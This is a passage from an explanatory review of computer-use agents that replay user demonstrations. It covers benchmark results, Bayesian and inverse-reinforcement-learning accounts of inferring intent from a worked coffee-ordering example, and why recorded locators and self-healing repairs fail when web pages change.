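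This check covers whether GPA has found a matching element, but not whether clicking it serves the user's purpose. On a results page with a new sponsored slot, GPA could use the search bar and filters to locate the first product with high confidence, even though that product is now the wrong one. In a Salesforce pilot of 16 desktop tasks at two levels of difficulty, Zhao and colleagues report that GPA succeeded more often than Gemini 3 Pro and ran ten times as fast. The sample is small, and the extra speed doesn't help the user when GPA repeats a wrong choice.

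Instruction Agent uses language models during replay but restricts them to the recorded list of instructions. For each instruction, one model finds the target and another writes the code for the action. A verifier then compares the screens before and after the action. If the action failed, a backtracker tries to restore the earlier screen, for instance by closing a pop-up, so the agent can retry the step. After a few unsuccessful attempts, the agent stops or asks for help. The verifier works better when an instruction includes the intended effect, as in "click the Windows Start icon to open the Windows Start menu".

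Li and colleagues tested Instruction Agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a virtual desktop. They drew 20 tasks at random from the 130 that three leading open-source agents had all failed, and had people record a demonstration of each. Instruction Agent completed 12 of the 20, or 60%. It completed 45% without its backtracker, and 40% without both the backtracker and the verifier. The other agents scored zero because the researchers chose only tasks those agents had failed, so the comparison doesn't measure the size of the improvement. The result is good evidence that a recording helps an agent through difficult steps, but because each demonstration showed the same task the agent then performed, it doesn't show what happens when the next task differs.

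*AppAgent-Claw* makes no model calls during replay. For each recorded click, it stores an image of the surrounding 96 by 96 pixels and a larger one of 240 by 160. During replay, it searches for the small image near the old position, then for the larger one across the monitor. If both searches fail, it clicks the recorded position, scaled to the current monitor. After a click, it can check whether the target of the next step has appeared.

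On one Mac, the system replayed five workflows ten times each, and all 50 runs succeeded. A second experiment ran three of the workflows three times under each of four conditions: unchanged, in dark mode, with the app zoomed, and from a different starting screen. All 36 runs succeeded. In dark mode, however, the small images never matched, and the system found 94.9% of the targets by position alone, which worked because the buttons had not moved.

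In the coffee order, new product photos could make both image searches fail. If the shop had also added the sponsored slot, the software would click the sponsored item at the old position. The check would still pass because the next target, the "Add to basket" button, would appear as expected.

### How well guidance worked

DemoCUA gives the agent a checklist of all subtasks but detailed steps only for the current one. The agent looks at the live screen, chooses an action, and moves to the next subtask when the screen meets the completion criterion. If the screen differs from the demonstration, the agent goes by the screen.

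An agent can't follow that rule reliably if it has only seen demonstrations that fit. *UI-Mate* therefore trained its model on three kinds of workflow. Most matched the screen. Some matched only partly, and the model had to correct the wrong steps. Others were irrelevant, and the model had to ignore them. The workflows also omitted minor actions such as scrolling and closing pop-ups, so the model couldn't succeed by copying alone.

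The main tests gave the 27-billion-parameter model a demonstration of the same task it was about to perform:

| Test set | Score without a demonstration | Score with one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 OSWorld tasks | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| 33 office tasks, partial credit | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| The same 33 tasks, fully completed | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 long tasks, mostly game development | 76.8% | 81.2% |

In one game-development task, the agent had to set which bullet a character fires. Without the demonstration, it changed one copy of the character instead of the reusable template, and treated the task as complete. The two operations look almost the same on screen. With the demonstration, it opened the template, because the recording showed which object the user meant.

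The OSWorld gain is larger than one should expect on ordinary tasks because the project chose tasks that its model failed without help but a stronger agent could solve. Even on these tasks, the agent did worse with a demonstration in four of 30 cases. *UI-Mate* suggests that the agent may have misapplied the procedure or followed it where it conflicted with the screen.

Testing agents on a different task from the one demonstrated would give better evidence of generalization. *UI-Mate* provides 45 pairs of demonstrations and new tasks that share a general procedure but differ in names, values and starting conditions, and reports only a pilot on ten pairs. The demonstrations helped on balance once the workflow repeated the recorded segment as many times as the new task required, but performance was still too unstable for a main result. A single recording does not show how many repetitions a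 new task needs, and in the pilot the workflow included the correct number.

ShowUI-Aloha's evaluation changed the task between demonstration and execution. For example, when the task was to copy all files whose names matched a pattern, the tester demonstrated copying one file, "pikachu", to another folder. The agent then attempted the original task once. Across the evaluation, it completed 217 of 361 tasks, or 60.1%. It did best in the Chrome browser, at 91.3%, and worst on tasks that involved several applications, at 37.6%. Most failures came from choosing the wrong element on the screen.

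Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the demonstrations by removing them on a subset of 30 tasks, and success fell from 63.3% to 36.7%, a difference of eight tasks. In one example, the task was to update a file in a Git repository, a folder whose changes a program tracks. An agent without a demonstration edited a copy elsewhere and then tried to submit a change that the repository didn't contain. ShowUI-Aloha had a demonstration in which the user first copied the file into the repository, and it did the same.

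These results are the best evidence here that one demonstration can help with a related task. However, the agent also received the new task in words, so it took the method from the demonstration but didn't have to infer the goal from it. Nobody could learn the rule "copy all matching files" from watching somebody move "pikachu".

In Alloy's user study, 12 participants aged 20 to 24 posted on social media, planned a trip and collected news, using a different method for each task. With Alloy, 9 of the 12 were satisfied with the result on the first attempt, compared with 7 using a written prompt and 10 using a workflow they built by hand. Demonstrations had the clearest advantage over prompts for the social media posts, where personal taste matters. All four people who used Alloy for the posts were satisfied, compared with one of the four who used a prompt. All 12 participants later adapted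 their Alloy workflow to a similar task within two attempts.

These differences could easily be due to chance, since only four people tested each combination of task and method, and the hand-built workflows did slightly better overall. The participants also judged the results themselves, so a workflow that chose a more expensive flight than necessary would count as a success if nobody noticed.

### Does the format of the demonstration matter?

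These systems also differ in their models, tasks and software, so their scores can't show which part of a written routine helps. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, changed only the format of the demonstrations. They tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 85 tasks in Google Slides. For each task, the model received the description and either no demonstration or the same recorded actions in one of four formats.

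One task was to make the title bold and set its size to 36 points. The flat format listed seven actions, from "click on title text box" to "press Enter". The grouped format divided them into "select title element", "apply bold formatting" and "set font size". The fullest format added a precondition and a postcondition to each group, such as "title text fully selected" and "title text is bold", and marked 36 as a parameter.

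The researchers ran each task three times per format, 1,275 runs in all, and counted it as passed if at least two runs succeeded. Of the 85 tasks, 43 had vague descriptions such as "make this slide look more professional":

| Format of the demonstration | Vague tasks passed, of 43 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 (76.7%) |
| Flat list of actions | 37 (86.0%) |
| Flat list with a type label on each action | 37 (86.0%) |
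| Actions grouped under named subgoals with type labels | 39 (90.7%) |
| Grouped actions with preconditions, postconditions and parameter labels | 39 (90.7%) |

Compared with no demonstration, grouped subgoals produced a statistically significant improvement (*p* = 0.031), but a flat list did not (*p* = 0.289). Adding preconditions, postconditions and parameter labels to the groups made no measurable difference. Xing and colleagues conclude that the grouping alone accounts for the effect, and recommend that recording software divide actions into named subgoals.

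The results for individual tasks suggest a more modest benefit from grouping. Six tasks that failed without a demonstration passed with either the grouped format or the flat list. The flat list did worse overall because it made the model fail two tasks that it could do unaided. In one of these, which was to make a title and subtitle consistent, the list mixed the actions on the two and the model confused them. Grouping thus prevented some harm, but the recorded actions themselves supplied what the model needed to do the six tasks. The difference is also small, at two tasks with one model and one application.

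On the other 42 tasks, which had precise descriptions, the model's pass rate was between 85.7% and 88.1% without a demonstration and in all four demonstration formats. But results on individual tasks changed. Demonstrations made three tasks possible by showing the model a procedure it hadn't found. Two others went from three successes in three runs to none in all four formats, because the recording contained colors or coordinates that didn't suit the task. The model followed these values even though the task description was precise and correct. Parameter labels, which mark such values as changeable, didn't prevent this.

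The tests also didn't measure how closely the result matched the demonstrator's taste. For the vague tasks, an automatic check accepted any reasonable change with suitable values. A title and subtitle passed if they had the same size and weight, whatever the user had chosen.

The experiment also does not show whether preconditions and postconditions help when conditions change. The software reset the presentation to a known state before each run, so a precondition such as "presentation open on slide 1" was always true. The model wrote its whole plan before the software carried out any of it, so it could not have compared the slide with the postcondition and changed course if a step had gone wrong.

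## Why a few demonstrations leave the user's intent uncertain

When a system turns a recording into a skill, it usually commits to one interpretation of what the user wanted. The recording may fit several interpretations equally well, but the finished skill includes no record of the others. A system that uses Bayesian inference keeps them all, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities after every demonstration. These probabilities also show how much a demonstration has narrowed down the user's intent, which for the coffee order is very little.

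### Bayes' rule and noisy choices

If *h* is a hypothesis and *D* is the list of demonstrations so far, Bayes' rule is

*p*(*h* | *D*) ∝ *p*(*h*) × the product of *p*(*d* | *h*) over every demonstration *d* in *D*

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The *prior*, *p*(*h*), is the probability of the hypothesis before any demonstration. The *likelihood*, *p*(*d* | *h*), is the probability that a user with the hypothesized intent would have done what the recording shows. The *posterior*, *p*(*h* | *D*), is the probability of the hypothesis given the demonstrations. The system computes it by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihoods, then dividing each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

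SMARTedit's version space was a strict version of this rule, with a likelihood of 1 for a hypothesis that reproduced the example and 0 for any other. One slip by the user could therefore eliminate the correct hypothesis. Likelihoods between 0 and 1 avoid this, but they require a model of how often people depart from their own aims. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use the standard one, the *noisily rational* model:

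*p*(*a* | *s*, *R*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/λ) ÷ the sum of exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/λ) over every available action *b*

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the situation, and *R* is a *reward function*, which scores how much the person values each outcome. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the person can expect from taking *a* in *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. The number λ sets the amount of noise. When it is close to zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, they choose at random. In between, they make a mistake less often the more reward it would lose them.

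Recovering the reward function *R* from behavior is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir developed a Bayesian version that combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions.

### The coffee order in numbers

Suppose the shop lists ten items, and four hypotheses about the user seem plausible. Each hypothesis predicts one item with probability 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine, about 0.011 each. The noisily rational model gives these probabilities if the user values the other nine items equally and the predicted item about 4.4λ more. The priors below are invented for the example.

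| Hypothesis | Prior | After one demonstration | After two | Purchase when the usual brand costs $31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first item listed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.003 | sponsored item |
| Buy the cheapest item | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.37 | unknown brand, $12 |
| Buy the usual brand | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.37 | usual brand, $31 |
| Buy the usual brand only under $20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | nothing |

In the first demonstration, the user buys the $14 bag, which is first in the list, the cheapest, and the usual brand. All four hypotheses give that purchase a probability of 0.9, so when the system multiplies each prior by 0.9 and divides by the sum, it gets the original priors back.

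In the second demonstration, the same bag is still the cheapest but appears third in the list. Under "first listed", the probability of choosing it was only 0.011, so the product is 0.2 × 0.011, or about 0.002. The other three products are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.18. When the four products are divided by their sum, 0.722, "first listed" falls to about 0.003 and the others rise to about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.25.

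The second demonstration nearly ruled out the hypothesis that the agent should buy the sponsored item. But when the usual brand costs $31, one of the three remaining hypotheses leads to buying the $12 bag, one to buying the $31 bag and one to buying nothing. Whichever the agent chooses, it is more likely to be wrong than right.

More demonstrations of the same kind won't distinguish the three remaining hypotheses. Each time the user buys a bag that is the cheapest, the usual brand and under $20, the system multiplies the weights of all three by 0.9, so their ratio stays at the prior 3:3:2 even after a hundred orders. The ratio also stays the same if we assume a noisier user. If each hypothesis gave its predicted item a probability of 0.6, "first listed" would fall to about 0.02 instead of 0.003, but the other three would remain at 3:3:2.

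A demonstration from a day when the usual brand isn't the cheapest would help. Suppose another brand costs $12, the usual brand still costs $14 and appears third, and the user buys the usual brand. The probability of "cheapest" drops below 0.01, while "usual brand" rises to about 0.60 and "usual brand only under $20" to about 0.40. To separate those two, the system has to observe what the user does when the usual brand costs more than $20. The user can't demonstrate that until the shop charges such a price, and if they then decide not to buy, they may not record anything.

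### What behavior alone cannot identify

The tie in the coffee order doesn't come from an unlucky choice of four hypotheses. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions could explain a person's behavior if an observer knew what the person would do in every situation and the person always acted optimally. Suppose the person always takes action *a*₁. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, this behavior is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

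(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

*P*₁ and *P*ₐ list the probabilities of moving between states under each action, *I* is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount on later rewards. (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* is the long-run value of each state if the person keeps taking *a*₁. The condition therefore requires *a*₁ to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. For a single purchase, it means only that the chosen bag is worth at least as much to the user as each alternative.

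Many reward functions make the observed behavior optimal. A reward function that is zero everywhere always does, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring the reward function that makes the observed action better than the next best by the widest margin. Such a rule selects one reward function but provides no evidence about what the person wants.

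Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, never changes which action is best. Other differences between the preferences that fit a demonstration matter only when conditions change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system built only to imitate behavior doesn't need the person's true preferences, as long as the inferred ones help it imitate. Similarly, an agent can reorder coffee on a day just like the recorded one without knowing why the user bought that bag, but it needs to know the reason when the price has more than doubled.

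*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. The reward there is a weighted sum of features, so each choice limits what the weights can be. In the coffee order, the features could be the usual brand and a low price. On the recorded day, the usual brand is also the cheapest, so the purchase fits any positive weights. If the user later pays $14 for the usual brand when another costs $12, the brand must be worth at least $2 extra to them. If the prices are instead $31 and $12, the agent still can't tell whether the user would pay the extra $19.

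As a remedy, Larian and colleagues propose varying the conditions. Their method first selects environments that limit the weights in different ways, then selects feedback within each. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had already shown in 2021 that observing a noisily rational person in sufficiently different environments can reduce the ambiguity. But someone who records a routine can rarely choose the conditions. For example, a person buying coffee records the purchase on a day they need coffee, at that day's prices.

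Larian and colleagues also compared demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. With five pieces of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible weights most, because choosing one option gives information about all the others. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between two outcomes narrowed the range further than demonstrations did. A comparison can also cover a case that hasn't happened yet: "Would you rather have the usual brand at $31 or this one at $12?"

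All these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns aims into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the link between a person's reward function and behavior a *planner*, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer then has to infer the planner and the reward function together, and for any behavior, every reward function fits with some planner. Three of their pairs, translated into the coffee order, are:

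- a user who values nothing and buys the usual brand regardless
- a user who values each action they in fact take, and nothing else
- a user who wants to avoid every one of those actions and always does the worst thing by their own standards

Watching the user for longer can't rule out any of these, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer can predict the person's behavior perfectly in every state.

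Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify what the user wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function. The three odd pairs take only a few more instructions than a description of the behavior. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds almost no length, so simplicity can't distinguish a user who wants good coffee from one who wants bad coffee and reliably fails to get it. They also argue that any account people would find reasonable must be longer, since it has to specify how strongly each bias affects the person. This last claim is a conjecture with qualitative support, but they prove in two lines that every reward function fits some planner.

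Shopping agents often can't tell whether a purchase reflects a preference or a habit. Suppose a user buys their usual brand of coffee at $31. They may think it's worth the money, or they may not have looked at the price. The noisily rational model treats mistakes as random, so an occasional lapse has little effect on what the agent infers. But if the user never looks at prices, an agent using this model will mistake the habit for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes distort this kind of inference.

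An agent can also be wrong about which options the user considered. If a $12 bag was far down the page and the user never scrolled to it, buying the $14 bag doesn't mean they rejected the cheaper one. A system that counts every item on the page as an option would still cut the probability of "cheapest" to under 1%. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and others (2020) showing that errors about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

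### How far prior knowledge narrows the field

People usually infer one another's aims from very little evidence. A colleague who watched the coffee order would never suspect that the buyer wanted bad coffee, and would probably guess that $31 is too much. Armstrong and Mindermann partly accept this objection to the results above. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. An agent that made the same assumptions could rule out the same absurd hypotheses.

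Earlier Bayesian systems could use such knowledge only if a designer wrote it down. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a comparison of intent-recognition methods, describes how these systems depended on hand-specified sets of goals and notes that newer work increasingly relies on large language models instead. A language model can suggest that the user wants "the usual brand, unless the price has jumped" even if nobody listed that goal in advance. This helps because Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of a hypothesis that isn't on the list.

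However, prior knowledge can't establish which of two hypotheses is true of a particular user. If both predict the demonstrations equally well, the demonstrations don't change the odds between them. Suppose a language model correctly judges that 80% of offices would refuse to pay $31. An agent that relies on this judgment will refuse for every office and be wrong for one in five. More recordings of $14 orders won't help it work out whether the office it works for would pay. The agent also needs a specific price limit for the coffee order. General knowledge suggests that most people have one, but it gives little reason to set this user's limit at $20 instead of $25.

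People also share fewer assumptions than the reply implies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which judgments about why people acted, or which choice was rational, varied across cultures and individuals. Even one person's account of their values can change with the order of the questions.

A user's words can provide evidence of what that particular user wants. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model uses an instruction to work out which features of the scene matter, so that the robot doesn't learn from accidental ones. A robot arm using this method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than with earlier language-based methods. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) combines language and actions in cooking tasks. When a person says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water, the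 robot considers pasta and rice and leans toward pasta. It asks a question only when the expected information is worth the interruption.

*Masked IRL* treats instructions, too, as often incomplete or ambiguous, and uses the demonstration to help interpret them. This works only when the demonstration contains the missing detail. A recording of one $14 purchase, for example, doesn't show the user's price limit.

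### Teaching and merely working

A demonstration is more informative when the person giving it is trying to teach. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with the concept "even numbers". The example sets "2, 2, 2" and "2, 18, 202" are both correct, and a random draw would produce either with the same probability. But someone who saw only the first set would probably conclude the concept was "the number 2". A good teacher therefore chooses examples that rule out likely misunderstandings.

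In their model, an observer watches a demonstration *j* and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function *R*. The teacher anticipates this and chooses the demonstration with probability

*p*(*j* | *R*) ∝ *p*(*R* | *j*)^α

where α measures how strongly the teacher favors the most informative option. The same idea applies to a user who can choose which day to record. Suppose the user wants the usual brand at any price. With the priors from the table, recording on a day when that brand is also first and cheapest leaves the correct hypothesis at 0.3. On a day when a different brand is cheapest and another item is first, the correct hypothesis would reach 0.59. A teacher with α = 1 would choose the more informative day about two times in three, and one with α = 5 would do so about 97% of the time. Someone who is merely working records on the day the coffee runs out.

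Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave like the model. In one experiment, 59 people moved through a grid toward one of three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show its location to a partner and earned a bonus if the partner did well. For two of the goals, approaching from one direction made the destination clearer along the way. People who were showing the goal to a partner chose that direction an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

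In a second experiment, with 58 people, crossing a colored tile was either safe or lost the player points, depending on the color. People only doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it went out of their way to cross safe colored tiles and often went back over them. The demonstrators revisited squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the others, and scored just as well. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm also recovered the true rewards more accurately from the demonstrators' routes, although it wasn't designed to recognize teaching.

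People don't always teach this way. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), most people who taught a game by demonstration simply played for the highest score. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone, and the rounds in which they played less well showed no clear teaching strategy. The difference may be partly due to what demonstrators had to give up. Crossing a safe tile in Ho and colleagues' experiment carried no penalty, while a player who collects an object just to show its value may lose points. Showing that the coffee brand matters at any price can also be expensive, since the surest way is to buy the $31 bag.

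Users of a recording feature know they are being recorded, but most are also doing a real task. If the system treats their actions as teaching, it may mistake incidental actions for intended steps. For example, if a user opens a second product page out of curiosity, the system could infer that the routine should include a comparison.

### Rational Inverse Reasoning

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies Bayesian intent inference to robots that see one to three demonstrations and get no instructions. It represents each hypothesis about the demonstrator's intent as an *explanation program*, a short Python function that takes a scene description and returns the goals, their order and any constraints. For example, a program might find every utensil on the table and require the robot to put each one upright in a pot, in order of size. In a new scene,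 the same program finds whatever utensils are there, and a planner works out new movements.

The system infers the program in a loop. A vision-language model takes the demonstrations as input and proposes several programs, so its general knowledge serves as the prior. The planner then scores each program by how rational the demonstration would have been if the person had intended that program. The model uses these scores, along with notes on which goals or constraints failed, to propose revised programs. The main tests used three rounds.

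To score a program, the planner compares what the person did with what they could have done. A person who wants a mug on a coaster can put it there directly or pull the coaster closer first. The planner samples many ways of carrying out each plan and assigns the plan a difficulty *F*, which is low when there are many easy ways to carry it out. The probability that the person chooses a plan is proportional to exp(−β*F*). This is the noisily rational model again, and a higher β means less noise in the person's choices. A detour is therefore evidence of an extra goal only if a more direct plan would have been better without that goal.

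A program also scores higher if it includes a requirement that the demonstration met but would have been unlikely to meet by chance. Few easy ways of moving a mug keep it upright throughout, so if the person did keep it upright, a program that requires this explains the movement much better than one that doesn't. The same reasoning shows why a spending limit is hard to infer from the coffee order. When the usual brand costs $14, a $20 limit excludes none of the ways to buy it, so staying under the limit provides no evidence that the user has one.

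Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on 35 tasks in a two-dimensional simulation, such as moving all the triangles to the bottom left. They ran each inferred program in new scenes, with three sets of objects and five layouts per set. The comparison system used the same vision-language model, which could revise its own answers but received no scores from the planner.

| Simulated tasks | Success with planner scores | Success without them |
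|---|---|---|
| 25 spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| 25 spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| 10 tasks with conditions, counting or ordering, three demonstrations | 24.0% | 14.5% |

On the spatial tasks, two extra demonstrations nearly doubled success when the system used planner scores, but hardly helped without those scores. Extra demonstrations can therefore help when the scenes differ, provided the system checks its hypotheses against the demonstrations.

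The researchers then tested a real robot arm on four longer tasks, including sorting colored blocks into matching bowls. They report that their system succeeded 42% of the time with one demonstration and 57% with three, which was 34 and 28 percentage points higher than planning with a vision-language model alone. These rates measure whether the planned behavior was right in the new scene and don't count dropped objects as failures. Removing only the planner's scores cut success with three demonstrations from 57% to 10%, a larger difference than the gain over the vision-language model.

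The system found the correct program for three of the four tasks, whether it had one demonstration or three, but four tasks are too few for precise estimates. The new scenes changed the objects and layouts while keeping the same goal, which the researchers already knew. The tests are therefore better evidence of whether the system can apply a goal to new objects than of whether it can infer how much a user would pay for coffee.

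People also found the simulated tasks difficult. Zandonati and colleagues showed videos of them to 24 participants, excluding one for misunderstanding the survey. The instructions included an example in which a blue box moves out of a corner and a red circle moves in, and listed ten explanations that fit it. One was "Move the red circle to the top-right-corner", and another was to move every "warm" colored object there. The participants' answers were far from perfect, and the system did better with three demonstrations than people did with one.

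The system often had the correct program among its candidates but did not rank it first. When Zandonati and colleagues counted a task as understood if any of the top five programs was correct, the system was as accurate as the participants. Counting the top ten made it more accurate than they were. But the robot uses only the highest-scoring program. In the coffee order, that would mean picking either "cheapest" or "usual brand", both at 0.37, and keeping no record of the tie. The researchers suggest using the uncertainty to make learning interactive.

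Their system also can't infer a goal that the person never achieved in any demonstration. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it elsewhere, the system gives "put the mug on the coaster" a probability of zero. This shortcut speeds up scoring, but people at a computer often fail at part of a task and carry on. If someone entered a discount code, had it rejected and paid the full price, a system with the same rule would never infer that they had wanted the discount.

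## What happens when the page layout changes

An agent with the correct coffee order can still buy the wrong coffee if the page has changed since the recording and it clicks the wrong button. Whether the agent fails visibly or silently on a changed page depends largely on the locator, which it uses to find the button.

### How a replay finds its target again

*Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, 2016) distinguishes two ways to find an element through a page's code. An attribute-based locator identifies the element by a property, such as its `id`, name or visible text. A structure-based locator identifies it by its place on the page, such as "the button in the first item of the list". Replay systems also use screen coordinates, saved images and models that read the screen.

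| Locator | Changes that defeat it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | a new banner, a resized window | a click on whatever is now there |
| Path through the page's code | added or deleted elements | an error if the path leads nowhere, otherwise the wrong element |
| Attribute, such as an `id` | renaming | an error, unless another element now has the old value |
| Visible text | rewording, or a second element with the same text | an error after rewording, possibly the wrong element after duplication |
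| Saved image | dark mode, a new icon, zooming | an error, or the wrong one of several identical buttons |
| A model's reading of the screen | look-alike elements, a vague description | often a plausible but wrong element |

A click at fixed coordinates always lands somewhere, so a moved button seldom causes an error at that step. A path through the page's code can either stop the replay or select the wrong button. For example, the path `/html/body/ul/li[1]/button` selects the button in the first item of a list. If a designer puts the whole list inside a new container, the path matches nothing and the replay stops. If the designer adds a new item at the top of the list, the path selects the new item's button instead of the original one.

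An `id` should be unique on its page, so renaming it normally causes an error during replay. But some sites number their ids by position, so `add-1` may belong to a different product next month. Visible text, which CoScripter used, still identifies a button after it moves. But if ten buttons all read "Add to basket", neither the text nor a saved image of one of them is enough to identify the right one.

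A model that reads the screen can handle changes that would break a rule requiring an exact match. For example, it can recognize "Add to cart" as the new wording of "Add to basket". Because it doesn't require an exact match, it can also mistake a similar element for the target. In ShowUI-Aloha's evaluation, most failures came from choosing the wrong element.

### Why recorded tests broke

Software testers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. They record a person using a website, then replay the recording on each new version to check that the site still works. Hammoudi studied why these recordings stop working in Selenium IDE, a browser tool that stores each step as an action, a locator and a value. Hammoudi, Gregg Rothermel and Paolo Tonella also reported the study in a 2016 conference paper with the same title.

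Hammoudi recorded tests for eight open-source web applications, among them the publishing system Joomla. She ran each version's tests on the next version, noted every cause of breakage, repaired the tests and moved on to the version after that. Across 453 versions she found 1,065 breakages:

| Cause | Breakages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Locator did not find an attribute | 474 | 44.5% |
| Locator did not find a place in the page's hierarchy | 131 | 12.3% |
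| Locator did not find the right index among similar elements | 116 | 10.9% |
| Locator did not find a text | 63 | 5.9% |
| Invalid, missing or unexpected value | 162 | 15.2% |
| Pop-up added or removed | 53 | 5.0% |
| Page reload added or removed | 38 | 3.6% |
| Session timeout made longer or shorter | 28 | 2.6% |

Locators account for 73.6% of the 1,065 breakages. Hammoudi derived the categories from the 722 breakages in five of the applications. The 343 breakages in the other three fit without any new category, so the categories seem to hold beyond the original five.

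The study counts how often each kind of locator broke but not how often the tests used it, so it doesn't show that attributes are the most fragile kind. Selenium IDE may have recorded more attributes than paths. Hammoudi expects other recording tools to produce the same categories, possibly in different proportions.

The study is also more useful for explaining why replays stop than for finding ones that go wrong without stopping, because it was a search for tests that had stopped working. In one of its examples, a form for registering a car on a campus has a name field, a checkbox and buttons for "Male" and "Female", in that order. The test selects "Male" by taking the third element of the form. If a new version drops the name field, the third element is "Female", and the test selects it without an error. The test breaks only several steps later, when it checks for a warning about an empty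 name field and finds none. A user's routine with no such check would submit the form with the wrong answer.

### How a self-healing locator can hide a failure

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) describes two ways software engineers responded to broken recordings. One is to generate locators that depend less on the page's structure, for instance by replacing a long path with a short one that relies on a stable attribute. The other is to repair a broken script by searching the new page for the element that best matches the old target in code or appearance. *WATERFALL* (Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco, 2016) proposed making such repairs incrementally, using the intermediate versions that often exist between two releases, so that each repair has to handle fewer changes.

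A script that repairs itself in this way is *self-healing*. It saves work when the target has only moved or changed its name, but it can also replace an error with a wrong click. Suppose the shop's results page had this code on the day of the recording:

```html
<li><b>Usual brand</b> <button id="add-1">Add to basket</button></li>
<li><b>Other brand</b> <button id="add-2">Add to basket</button></li>
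```

The shop then renames its ids and inserts a sponsored item:

```html
<li><b>Sponsored brand</b> <button id="buy-a">Add to basket</button></li>
<li><b>Usual brand</b> <button id="buy-b">Add to basket</button></li>
<li><b>Other brand</b> <button id="buy-c">Add to basket</button></li>
```

A plain locator looks for `add-1`, finds nothing and stops. A self-healing locator has stored four features of the recorded button and clicks the element that shares the most of them, provided it shares at least half:

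| Feature of the recorded button | Sponsored brand | Usual brand | Other brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its `id` is `add-1` | no | no | no |
| It is a button | yes | yes | yes |
| Its text is "Add to basket" | yes | yes | yes |
| It is in the first item of the list | yes | no | no |
| Matching features | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The script clicks the sponsored item and every later step works, so the repair has turned a visible failure into a silent one.

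A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this, because any threshold that blocked the wrong click would also block some correct ones. If the shop had renamed its ids without adding a sponsored item, the correct button would also have matched three of the four features and received the same score.

Storing the brand name beside the button as a fifth feature only brings the usual brand up to a tie with the sponsored item, at three matching features each. To break the tie correctly, the script has to give the name more weight than the position, which assumes that the user chose the coffee by its brand. But for a user who records "open the latest invoice", the position at the top of the list matters and the name beside the button doesn't. The right repair rule therefore depends on which feature the user was choosing by, and the demonstration doesn't show that.

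### Learned skills on redesigned websites

Agents that use skills don't depend on one stored locator, since a language model can look at the page and change course. Chen and colleagues built SkillShift-Bench to test how well skills learned on one version of a website work on another. Its 355 tasks use three systems that the researchers hosted themselves: GitLab, where programmers manage projects; Magento, which runs online shops; and WordPress, which publishes websites. The benchmark changes these sites in three ways:

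- A *contextual shift* replaces the site with a redesigned one. GitLab goes from version 12.0.0 to 16.0.6 and Magento from 1.9.3 to 2.4.6, while WordPress keeps its content and gets a new theme.
- A *perceptual shift* alters fonts, spacing, button styles, element attributes and parts of the page's code, but leaves the text and functions of the relevant elements alone.
- An *execution shift* puts an overlay across the whole page, which the agent must dismiss once before it can click anything else.

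Four methods learned skills on the old sites. AWM writes workflows as text and adds them to the model's prompt. ASI turns the agent's successful runs into short Python programs. SkillWeaver explores a site, practices on it and saves what works as functions. WALT finds features of the site, such as search, and wraps each one as a tool. None of them learned from a user's recording, so the results apply to demonstrated routines only to the extent that the routines, like these skills, store a procedure that depends on the old page.

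The table gives the percentage of tasks that each method completed, averaged over three language models:

| Condition | AWM | ASI | SkillWeaver | WALT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old site | 50.1 | 53.7 | 35.1 | 46.8 | 46.4 |
| Old site, altered code and styling | 43.4 | 48.8 | 28.8 | 43.5 | 41.1 |
| Old site, overlay | 22.5 | 24.4 | 15.6 | 25.5 | 22.0 |
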